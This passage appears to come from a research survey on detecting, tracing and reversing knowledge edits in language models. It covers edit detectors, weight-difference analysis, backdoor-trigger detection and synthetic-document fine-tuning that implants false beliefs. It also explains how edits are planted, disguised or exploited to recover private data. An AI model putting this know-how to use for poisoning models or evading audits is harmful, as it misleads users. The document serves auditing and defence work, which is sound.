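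An auditor rarely has a list of known edits to train a detector on. But if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can edit the public model, train a detector on it and apply the detector to the fine-tuned version. The researchers tried this with instruction-tuned versions of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For ROME edits from zsRE, the F1 fell slightly on GPT-2 XL, from 96.6 to 95.0, and further on GPT-J, from 98.0 to 91.1, which is still good. These edits came after the fine-tuning, so the test doesn't cover models that were edited first and fine-tuned afterwards.

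They then also changed the source of the edits, training the detector on one dataset and testing it on the other. Its F1 score was still 83 to 91 per cent for ROME edits and 70 to 77 for MEMIT edits. For MALMEN edits, the score fell to 25.9 per cent on GPT-J and 6.8 on GPT-2 XL when the detector was trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact. On a balanced test set, an F1 of 6.8 means that the detector found at most 7 per cent of the edited facts. The researchers suspect that MALMEN's small changes differ between the two datasets.

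The researchers got a less dramatic result, but one that matters more for everyday use, when they paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same object, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". For MEMIT edits to GPT-J on zsRE, the detector's F1 fell from 88.7 to 71.3. Recall stayed high, so the drop came from false alarms. The precision and recall figures imply that the share of unedited facts the detector flagged rose from about 13 to 64 per cent. On CounterFact, it rose only from about 20 to 27 per cent. The detector seems to respond partly to the answer itself. If ROME edits had the same problem, a detector run on PoisonGPT might also flag the true statement that Yuri Gagarin was the first man in space.

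The detector may also miss collateral changes, which are answers that an edit alters by accident. It learns to recognise the facts that edits target, and an accidentally changed answer counts as unedited. An accidental change usually involves a weaker push than the edit itself, so it may well lack the confidence that gives an edit away. Even if the detector does not flag an answer, the original model may have answered differently.

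### False alarms when edits are rare

Suppose somebody has edited 10 of the 100,000 facts that people could ask a model about, and a detector catches 95 per cent of edited facts but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will find 9 or 10 of the edits and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 530 will be correct.

The same detector would look excellent in a balanced test. If π is the share of facts that are edited and f is the share of unedited facts that the detector flags, then

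precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

If a detector flags 95 per cent of edited facts and 5 per cent of unedited ones, its precision on a balanced test, where half the facts are edited, is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05), or 95 per cent. When only 10 in 100,000 facts are edited, the same detector's precision is 0.19 per cent, because there are far more unedited facts for it to flag by mistake.

Starting from a short list of suspect facts restores most of the precision. If an auditor can narrow the search to 100 facts that include all 10 edits, the detector still finds 9 or 10 of the edits and raises only 4 or 5 false alarms, so about two in three flags are correct. The table adds three of the detectors measured on GPT-J, assuming their error rates are the same in both situations.

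| Detector | Edits found, of 10 | False alarms among 99,990 other facts | False alarms among 90 other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9.5 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| ROME, zsRE | 9.7 | 1,400 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 7.7 | 20,400 | 18 |
| MALMEN, CounterFact | 6.2 | 38,000 | 34 |

The long search still saves work, because an auditor can check the 5,000 flagged facts instead of all 100,000, and could start with those the detector scores highest. But an auditor with a short list of facts whose answers are known could look them up and find any falsehood that way. For such facts, the detector mainly helps to explain where an error came from. It could be more useful for claims that are hard to look up.

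### Identifying what kind of edit it was

Knowing that an answer was edited doesn't tell a user whether to distrust it, because correcting a fact leaves the same traces as inserting a false one. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) therefore trained classifiers to sort answers into six groups: unedited answers, factual updates, misinformation, offensive content, bias and harmful advice. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-2 XL, edited with the add-on memory GRACE or with one of two methods that train part of the model.

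The average F1 was 74.5 per cent, and the best classifier got about 14 per cent of cases wrong. Factual updates were the easiest to identify. Unedited answers were the hardest, and the classifiers often labelled them as edited. In one case, the opening words of an unedited answer about how to become an adult film star had probabilities close to 1, and the classifier labelled the answer harmful advice. Li and colleagues think the high probabilities caused the error.

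These classifiers may not have learned much about editing. One that read only the question and answer, with no probabilities or internal signals, scored 77 per cent on Llama 3.1 after a single layer was fine-tuned, compared with 86 per cent for the best classifier, which also used the probabilities. After GRACE edits, the text-only classifier did just as well as the one with probabilities. Offensive text is recognisable whether or not an edit produced it, and the factual updates came from a different dataset than most of the harmful edits, so their style may have given them away.

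Li and colleagues also found that their classifiers' scores depended little on how many edits had succeeded, and concluded that even failed edits leave traces. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers can often identify the group from the question alone, which is the same whether or not the edit worked. Running the classifiers on the original model's answers to the same questions would show how much the edits contribute to the scores.

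None of this distinguishes a plausible lie from a plausible correction. Doing so would require knowing the truth or the editor's purpose. One research aim of Red Hat's *LLM Forensics*, a project with Brno University of Technology that began in 2025, is to find reliable criteria for telling malicious changes from legitimate ones.

### Detectors that need only probabilities

Only someone who can run the model can see its internal state, but services sometimes return probabilities with the answer. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, using the top 10 probabilities usually worked almost as well as using the top 1,000. When Li and colleagues compared commercial services, OpenAI and DeepSeek supplied the top 20, Grok supplied the top 8, and Claude supplied none.

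In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the top 10 to detect false facts that somebody had added to the prompt without the user's knowledge. Their classifier reached an F1 of 83 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the untouched prompts. The untouched prompts contained only the question, while the altered ones also contained the false fact and several worked examples. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect any added text, in which case it would also flag prompts to which a system had added accurate retrieved documents. Adding true statements in the same format would be a good control.

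*DualSentinel* (2026) looks for a similar sign while the model is writing. It tracks entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, and stops the answer if entropy stays unusually low and steady for a stretch. A planted response can cause this, but presumably so can a famous quotation the model has memorized.

### What the auditor has to know beforehand

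All the classifiers for edited weights need a list of facts to test, with a prompt for each. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves unsolved the more basic problem of detecting whether a model has been edited at all. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) needs no such list because it works from the weights.

The auditor must also guess which editing method was used, because the main experiments tested each detector on the same method it was trained on. Detectors have had mixed results on other methods. Li and colleagues call their results across methods promising, because the classifiers kept more than 60 per cent of their usual performance in 111 of 144 comparisons. That threshold is low, since a classifier whose F1 fell from 80 to 49 would still meet it. In 2026, Mao and colleagues trained a similar detector on GPT-2 XL that caught ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy but did not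 generalise well to methods it hadn't been trained on. An auditor could train one detector for each known method and run them all, but the false alarms would add up, and edits made with a new method could still go undetected.

The evidence also comes from small models, the newest released in 2024, and the original study left out facts added by fine-tuning. For now, a flag from such a detector is a reason to check the answer, and the lack of a flag is weak evidence that the answer is unedited.

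## Recovering and undoing an edit from the weights

An auditor who can read a model's weights can often work out what an edit changed, and can sometimes undo it. How well this works depends on what other information the auditor has. Using only the edited model, researchers restored the original answer for 94.5 per cent of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, but only 62.9 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B, by removing the strongest parts of the edited matrix. With a few thousand known edits to learn from, researchers found a single set of weights whose removal reversed about 70 to 80 per cent of new edits. By comparing the edited model with the original, they could pick out nearly every edited subject from a list of candidates.

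### Naming the object that an edit inserted

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents EditScope, a method that trains a model to name the new object of an edit. It keeps the prompt fixed and varies one of the model's weight matrices, the reverse of the usual setup.

The prompt is five new tokens with random vectors, which only give the model some input to process. The researchers made hundreds of ROME edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and saved the edited matrices. In training, they put one of these matrices into the model, fed in the five tokens and adjusted the other weights in the same layer until the model produced the edit's object. After training on 600 matrices, the model could usually produce the right object for new ones too. For example, if an edit had moved a landmark to Rome, the model would answer "Rome" when given that edit's matrix. The table gives the percentage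 of objects the model named correctly, for the original ROME code and the corrected version.

| Model | ROME | ROME, new relations | Corrected ROME | Corrected ROME, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

For a model like PoisonGPT, the ideal output would be "Yuri Gagarin", and the auditor could then look for questions to which that is the wrong answer. A separate classifier narrows the search by predicting the relation from the edited matrix. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65 per cent of the time on GPT-2 XL and 27 per cent on Llama 3, compared with about 3 per cent for random guessing.

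These results are less general than they look. The paper assumes that the auditor has no copy of the original matrix, but the researchers made their training edits on the original model. An auditor without it would have to add practice edits to the suspect model, so every training matrix would also contain the unknown edit. CounterFact, the source of the main test facts, also repeats many answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* counted only 236 different true answers among 3,000 of its facts. Holding some objects out of training would therefore be a harder test than holding out some relations.

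EditScope also worked on MEND edits (over 99 per cent) and on MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 (91 per cent), but less well on MEMIT edits to Mistral 7B (66 per cent). It failed almost completely on AlphaEdit edits (2 to 3 per cent). The paper's explanation is that AlphaEdit makes the new object less prominent. This doesn't fit well with the measurements by Gupta and colleagues, who found nearly the same overconfidence after AlphaEdit and MEMIT edits to Llama 3. A likelier reason is that AlphaEdit writes in directions that ordinary keys hardly use, so the signal from five meaningless tokens may never reach the edit.

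### Removing the strongest components

To undo an edit without the original matrix, the auditor has to guess which part of the edited matrix is the edit. The singular value decomposition helps with this. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction v in the input and returns one direction u in the output, multiplied by a number σ, its singular value. The sum lists the components from largest singular value to smallest. A ROME update has the same form as a single component, so a strong edit may appear near the top of the list.

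Suppose the original matrix is the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and an edit adds 10 to its top-left entry. The edited matrix has the rows (11, 0) and (0, 1), and its singular values are 11 and 1. Given the input (1, 1), the original returns (1, 1) and the edited matrix returns (11, 1). If the auditor removes the top component, the output becomes (0, 1). This removes the 10 that the edit added but also the 1 that belonged to the original matrix, so the error in the first coordinate falls from 10 to 1 rather than to 0.

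Now suppose the original matrix had a strength of 20 in the second direction. After the edit, the singular values are 20 and 11. Removing the top component then deletes original content and leaves the edit in place.

The number of components that must be removed to undo an edit differs between models. In GPT-2 XL, the top component of an edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, and removing it restored 87 per cent of the original answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several components. Removing one restored 5 per cent of the answers, and removing 15 restored 80 per cent.

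The table shows the best result for each combination in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change five or six matrices, and the researchers removed the same number of components from each.

| Edit | Model | Original answers restored (%) | Components removed per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one fact | GPT-2 XL | 94.5 | 11 |
| ROME, one fact | GPT-J | 80.0 | 14 |
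| ROME, one fact | Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 15 |
| ROME, one fact | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9 | 10 |
| MEND, one fact | GPT-2 XL | 74.4 | 1 |
| MEND, one fact | GPT-J | 71.0 | 1 |
| MEMIT, one fact | Mistral 7B | 74.8 | 54 |
| MEMIT, one fact | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.9 | 33 |
| AlphaEdit, one fact | GPT-2 XL | 81 | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, one fact | Llama 3 8B | 64 | 2,162 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 facts | GPT-J | 59 | 105 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 facts | Mistral 7B | 67 | 490 |
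| MEMIT, 1,000 facts | Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 1,065 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 facts | GPT-2 XL | 81 | 550 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 facts | Llama 3 8B | 63 | 1,065 |

The method works well even with many edits, and writing the 1,000 facts in ten successive batches instead of one made little difference. But these scores overstate how often the old fact returns, because they compare only the first token. When asked where Malha is, the original GPT-J began its answer with "the state of São" and the repaired model began with "the north of the country". This counts as a success because both answers start with "the".

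A better sign is that the next-token probabilities moved back towards the original model's. On GPT-J, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell from 11.6 after the ROME edits to 0.2 after the repair. On Qwen2.5 it fell only from 9.0 to 1.5.

Removing the new answer is easier than restoring the original one. After the repair, GPT-J still gave the new answer for only 2 per cent of the ROME edits, but it gave the original answer for only 80 per cent. In one example, GPT-2 XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, an edit changed the answer to Venezuela, and the repaired model placed the road in Mexico. A user could not tell that "Mexico" resulted from a repair.

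### What an auditor would still have to guess

The researchers chose how many components to remove by checking which number restored the most original answers, which an auditor with only the edited model can't do. The choice matters little for ROME edits, because the scores level off after a few components. It matters a great deal for MEND edits, where removing one component restored 71 per cent of GPT-J's original answers but removing two restored only 11 per cent.

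Repairing AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 means removing 2,162 components from each edited matrix, in several layers. Each matrix has at most 4,096, so this deletes more than half of them. The researchers checked general ability only after a much milder repair, in which they removed 15 components after single ROME edits to Llama 3. The repaired models did as well as the edited ones on six language tests.

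The auditor also has to know which matrix to repair. In the two GPT models, a ROME edit pushes more than 80 per cent of the matrix's rows in the same direction. This makes the rows much more alike than in other layers, so the edited layer is easy to find. In Llama 3, the edit pushes about half the rows in one direction and half in the other, and leaves no such sign.

Removing components could also show whether anyone has edited a model at all, which classifiers of single facts don't determine. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 components and each time had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages. With an edited matrix, GPT-J wrote an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 with the original matrix. For Llama 3 the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. A test based on this difference would need a threshold, and the averages don't show how many unedited models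 the test would flag as edited.

Mao and colleagues concluded from a preliminary analysis that changes to the weights are hard to revert without the original model. This is too pessimistic for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL but accurate for MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, where about half the answers were not recovered.

Removing the top components also removes edits that the owner wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a method for reversing chosen edits while leaving the others in place, based on the hypothesis that each edit occupies only a few of the strongest components. According to the paper, the method largely works and keeps general ability close to the edited model's, but edits are likely to stay separable only when their number is moderate.

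### One mask for many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests whether different edits depend on the same weights. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry sets the weights to zero where the mask has a zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The researchers trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix. The training favours a mask that makes the old object more probable than the new one, deletes at most about a tenth of the weights, and keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. They then applied the mask to 1,700 other edits. If every edit depended on its own weights, the mask should fail on these. For MEMIT, they trained on one batch of 1,000 facts, masked only one of the edited layers, and tested on another batch of 1,000.

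| Edit and model | Weights deleted (%) | Old object preferred again (%) | Same top answer as the original (%) | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
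| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7 per cent of cases. On ten relations left out of its training, the mask also reversed 77 per cent of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent on Llama 3.2.

The mask's effect on perplexity varies. Where an edit had damaged the model's language, the mask repaired much of the damage. In the most extreme case, a single ROME edit had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to almost 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55. On Llama 3.2, though, the mask raised perplexity by 1.7, on top of the 1.3 added by the MEMIT batch it was meant to undo.

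Training the mask requires the original model's predictions, and an auditor who has the original model can put the old matrix back. A mask would be more useful for an edited copy that also contains changes worth keeping, such as training for a particular job, but the experiments don't include such copies. They also don't test edits made with AlphaEdit or MEND.

### Evidence that the old fact survives

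The mask's success is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT don't erase the old fact. Suppose an edit makes a model output that Marie Curie discovered krypton, and masking restores "radium." The edits used to train the mask didn't include this fact, so the mask can't have supplied the answer. It must have come from the weights that remained.

To see what the edit does instead, the researchers split the new object's score into the parts that attention and the feed-forward steps contribute at each layer. After an edit, the later feed-forward steps contributed about as much as they do for ordinary facts, but the later attention steps contributed far more. In Llama 3.2, this increase occurred in layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed the increase and left most feed-forward contributions unchanged. The researchers conclude that later attention picks up the edit's amplified signal, which outweighs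 the old fact.

They also kept the mask active while ROME made new edits to GPT-2 XL, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights, but more than a third of the edits still worked, so ROME can often succeed without those weights. Any damage to the layer might also make editing harder, and a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from that. The role of attention needs a separate test, because the mask weakens the signal at its source and the attention surge may fade only as a result. Damping only the later attention, with the edit left in place, would show whether attention is the cause.

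One proposed use of a mask is to lock a model against malicious edits. This wouldn't stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can compute the edit without the mask.

### Reading the edited subjects from the difference

An auditor who has the model from before and after the edit can undo it by restoring the old matrix. Finding out what the edit was about still matters if the same person may have edited other models or if the publisher has declared only some of the changes. Sun and colleagues showed that an auditor can identify the edited subjects from ΔW, the difference between the two matrices.

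ROME's update contains the edited subject's key k∗, multiplied by C⁻¹ to protect other subjects. Multiplying the update by C cancels this correction:

ΔW C = r k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Every row of the result is a multiple of the key. In the earlier example with k∗ = (1, 0), where C had the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the rows of ΔW were multiples of (1, −0.5). Multiplying (1, −0.5) by C gives (0.75, 0), which is 0.75 times k∗.

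To identify the edited subject from its key, the auditor runs the original model on many candidate subjects in a standard sentence, such as "The mother tongue of … is", and picks the candidate whose key is closest in direction to the one from the edit. The sentence doesn't have to resemble the edit, because a subject's key hardly depends on the words around the subject.

When MEMIT writes N facts together, the same multiplication gives

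ΔW C = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ

Each row is now a mixture of the N edited keys. The auditor can't unmix them, but can find the space they span by taking the N strongest input directions of ΔW C as the columns of a matrix V. A candidate with key k gets the score

score = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

which is 1 if k lies entirely within that space and 0 if it is at right angles to it. For example, if the edited keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 0.6. An unedited subject with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score 1 and cause a false alarm, but with thousands of dimensions and only 100 edits such accidents are rare. The number of nonzero singular values of ΔW also gives N, so the auditor learns how many facts the edit wrote. AlphaEdit's projection hides part of each key, and the auditor applies the same projection to the candidates before comparing them.

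With 2,000 candidates, the method found the subject of every ROME edit tested. After batches of 100 MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits, it found 94 to 99 per cent of the subjects in GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Expanding the list to ten million candidates with names from the film database IMDb lowered the figure for MEMIT by at most 3 percentage points. For MEMIT, an auditor who lacks the editor's exact C can estimate it from 100 text samples and do about as well.

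Recall also stayed at 94 per cent or more when the researchers made up to ten successive batches of 100 edits. This result is less impressive if they used the usual 2,000 candidates, because choosing 1,000 of them at random would find half the edited subjects.

The method finds only subjects that are on the list of candidates, so it would miss PoisonGPT's edit, whose subject was a description, if the list held only names. An auditor would have to add descriptions too, and there is no obvious limit to how many. An editor can also disguise an edit to make it harder to trace.

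### The risk to private data

Developers may edit a model to remove private information it has memorised, but the edit can help an attacker find that information. Suppose a developer publishes an open model, learns that it gives out Alice's phone number, and releases an edited version. Anyone who kept the first version can compare the two sets of weights, find Alice's name, and ask the first version for her number. Before the edit, an attacker would have had to guess whom to ask about.

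To find out what to ask, Sun and colleagues compare how uncertain the two versions are about many possible questions on the subject. They measure this with the entropy H of the next token:

score = (H_before − H_after) / H_after

A question scores 29 if an edit lowers its entropy from 3 to 0.1, but only 0.2 if the entropy falls from 3 to 2.5.

After 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the right wording ranked first among 1,000 candidates about half the time and in the top 20 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The whole attack, from the weights to the old answer, succeeded on the first guess for 32 to 35 per cent of the edits and within 20 guesses for 74 to 81 per cent. On zsRE, whose questions vary more, it succeeded on the first guess for 7 to 28 per cent and within 20 guesses for 42 to 65 per cent.

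These tests used public facts, such as an actress's mother tongue, and a model may recall private details like phone numbers less reliably. Still, a developer who edits an open model to protect someone should assume that others can identify that person from the edit. Withdrawing the unedited model may not be enough, because if an edit only suppresses a fact, the methods that restore original answers could recover the private detail from the edited model alone.

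An honest developer with no private information to protect has less reason to object to such checks. If a publisher declares three corrections and ΔW contains twelve, an auditor knows that nine were not declared and can look for their subjects. Sun and colleagues recommend that platforms and policymakers consider a standard requirement that edits be auditable.

### Edits in models with further training

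People often fine-tune an open model before using it, and this can weaken an edit even if nobody knows the edit is there. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, fine-tuned edited models on reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. The outcome depended heavily on the model. When they trained all the weights, the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits fell from 86 to 23 per cent on Llama 2, but only from 99 to 98 per cent on GPT-J.

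AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile than MEMIT's under LoRA fine-tuning. For 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, success fell from 93 to 50 per cent with AlphaEdit, and from 51 to 47 per cent with MEMIT. The study's separate count of lost edits is less reliable than these success rates. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, it shows no losses after one kind of training, although success fell by 66 percentage points.

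Fine-tuning an edited model can remove the new answer without restoring the original one. For example, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model, but still left many in place. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 2 preferred the new answer in 96 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning the edited layers lowered this to 66 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the original model.

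Developers who want their corrections to last have conflicting evidence on whether to freeze the edited layers during fine-tuning. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) found that models forget edited facts more easily than facts from their original training, and that freezing the edited layers helps preserve the edits. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, however, only 72 per cent of the edits survived when those layers were frozen, compared with 98 per cent when every layer was trained.

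None of the three main recovery methods has a reported test on a model fine-tuned after the edit. If the fine-tuning leaves the edited matrix alone, as LoRA often does, ΔW stays the same and the calculation by Sun and colleagues should still work. If the fine-tuning changes every weight, ΔW includes the changes from training as well as the edit, and the number of nonzero singular values no longer gives the number of edited facts. The same problem arises with the news summariser that Youssef and colleagues imagined, where the attacker fine-tunes the model first and then adds the falsehoods.

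Research on backdoors suggests that comparing a model's weights with the original weights can still help after fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the strongest directions of the weight difference to recognise prompts that contain a trigger. This method caught all such prompts in five test models. Without subtracting the original weights, it caught them all in only two models, and in one it did no better than chance.

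*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the token whose processing the training changed most. It corrects for directions that every fine-tuning of the same base model amplifies, since these would otherwise hide the trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) lists the tokens most affected by the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's change, on a single page that another language model can review.

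In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. In two small demonstrations, models with the add-on accurately described their hidden behaviours and newly learned facts. An edit to a single fact would be a harder test, because the model would have much less to describe.

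## Facts implanted by training on invented documents

Fine-tuning can also implant a false fact on purpose, often with more consistent results than ROME or AlphaEdit. Researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that take the false claim for granted, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way applied the false fact in related reasoning and defended it when challenged, unless it was plainly absurd. Auditors have still found most such changes, easily when they had the original model and sometimes without it, partly because the models they tested tend to reveal content from their training documents.

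### How researchers make the documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a chosen claim is true, such as that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F (about 230 °C instead of 175 °C). A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then invents specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them once. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly 80 dollars. They added 40,000 ordinary web texts and used LoRA to fine-tune the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

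Models trained on paraphrases of the description did as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but applied the false fact less often to questions that only touched on it. Varied documents present the fact in many contexts, while ROME writes it at one subject's key, which may be why training on them spreads a fact further than ROME does.

The method is useful for building test models because researchers who know exactly what they planted can check whether an audit finds it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a later post, mostly follows the same procedure.

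### Three tests of belief

Slocum and colleagues measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact by how closely the fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested this in three ways.

The researchers first tested whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. They asked the cake model to program a smart oven, to advise on safety in a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They then tested whether the model kept to the fact when challenged. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Claude classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous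 answers.

The third test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted fact. An implanted fact passed only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the original fact false.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* replicates some earlier results with this method and argues that language models have loose collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. For example, one test model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

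### Which false claims took hold

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in four groups. For a stricter version of the third test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, including the implanted ones. They tested each probe on a topic it had not seen in training.

| Group | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
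|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed all |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Found |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Found |

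The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of these claims deny a surprising event that really happened, so the original model already gave them a fairly high probability, and training had little to change. More generally, the probability the original model gave the false answer predicted fairly well how firmly training would implant the claim. The easiest claims to implant are therefore probably ones that many readers would also accept.

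If the last column lists a fact as missed, a probe trained on other topics did not generalise to this one, but the model's activity may still contain traces of the training. The model may also treat a fact as true even if the probe found it, because the invented documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this difference.

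Longer reasoning did little to help models reject implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and the true version in at most 10 per cent of cases. For cakes, it noted that 350 °F is common advice but still recommended the false 450 °F.

The researchers put a warning at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but barely affected belief in the others, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. Training on chats that instructed the model to pretend that the claim was true did prevent the belief. Teaching the model about the method beforehand made no difference. In the online discussion *Intentionally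 misleading LLMs in this way*, a researcher argues that telling a model that somebody has used the method on it would remove most of the hazard of misleading it. This may be fairer to the model and its users, but since teaching the model about the method had no effect, it probably wouldn't remove the false belief.

### Comparison with prompting and AlphaEdit

Prompting worked nearly as well as training on invented documents until someone challenged the model. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and kept the best. The prompted model used the false fact in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, but often abandoned it in a debate or when told to scrutinise its beliefs.

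AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything. One invented claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, because of how the brain responds to such patterns. When asked to improve a trading program, the model trained on invented documents built this theory into the program and cited its fictional discoverer, while the model edited with AlphaEdit proposed an ordinary system of price alerts.

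The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the researchers had to cut each description into many short statements, and a claim like "the amendment passed by a narrow margin" loses its meaning without the others. The result shows that AlphaEdit can't implant a whole story, even with many more rewordings of each statement. For single facts, the poor performance of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on chained questions is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

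### Comparing internal activity before and after

Although the document-trained models behaved consistently, their training left a strong trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the implanted fact. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's internal vector in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result:

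δ̄ = (1/N) Σ (h_tuned − h_original)

Averaging cancels whatever depends on the particular text and leaves a constant shift. The researchers converted this shift into the words it makes more likely, which included "culinary" for a model fine-tuned on documents about cake. They also added a multiple of the shift to the fine-tuned model's activity while it wrote. When asked for a joke, the model then described a baking method.

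They gave these clues to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the training had been about. GPT-5 could also ask both models five questions. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. Of the 33 test models, 20 had implanted facts. The others had been trained to give bad advice, hide a secret word, or express a love of cats.

| Investigator | General aim found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
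|---|---|---|
| With clues, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With clues, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without clues, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

For an implanted fact, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the topic. The 91 per cent therefore means that the investigator usually learned that a model had been trained on documents about cake baking, but not necessarily that the model now gave the wrong temperature. Knowing the topic still narrows the search greatly. The clues also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, so an auditor might be able to use an older release for the comparison.

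### Ordinary text and artificial test models

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they took out the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lies along δ̄ and put in the original model's:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

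For example, suppose δ̄ points along the first coordinate. If the original vector is (2, 5) and the fine-tuned one is (4, 6), the new vector is (2, 6). This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the invented documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect from overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activity in almost any direction did some harm, so the result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

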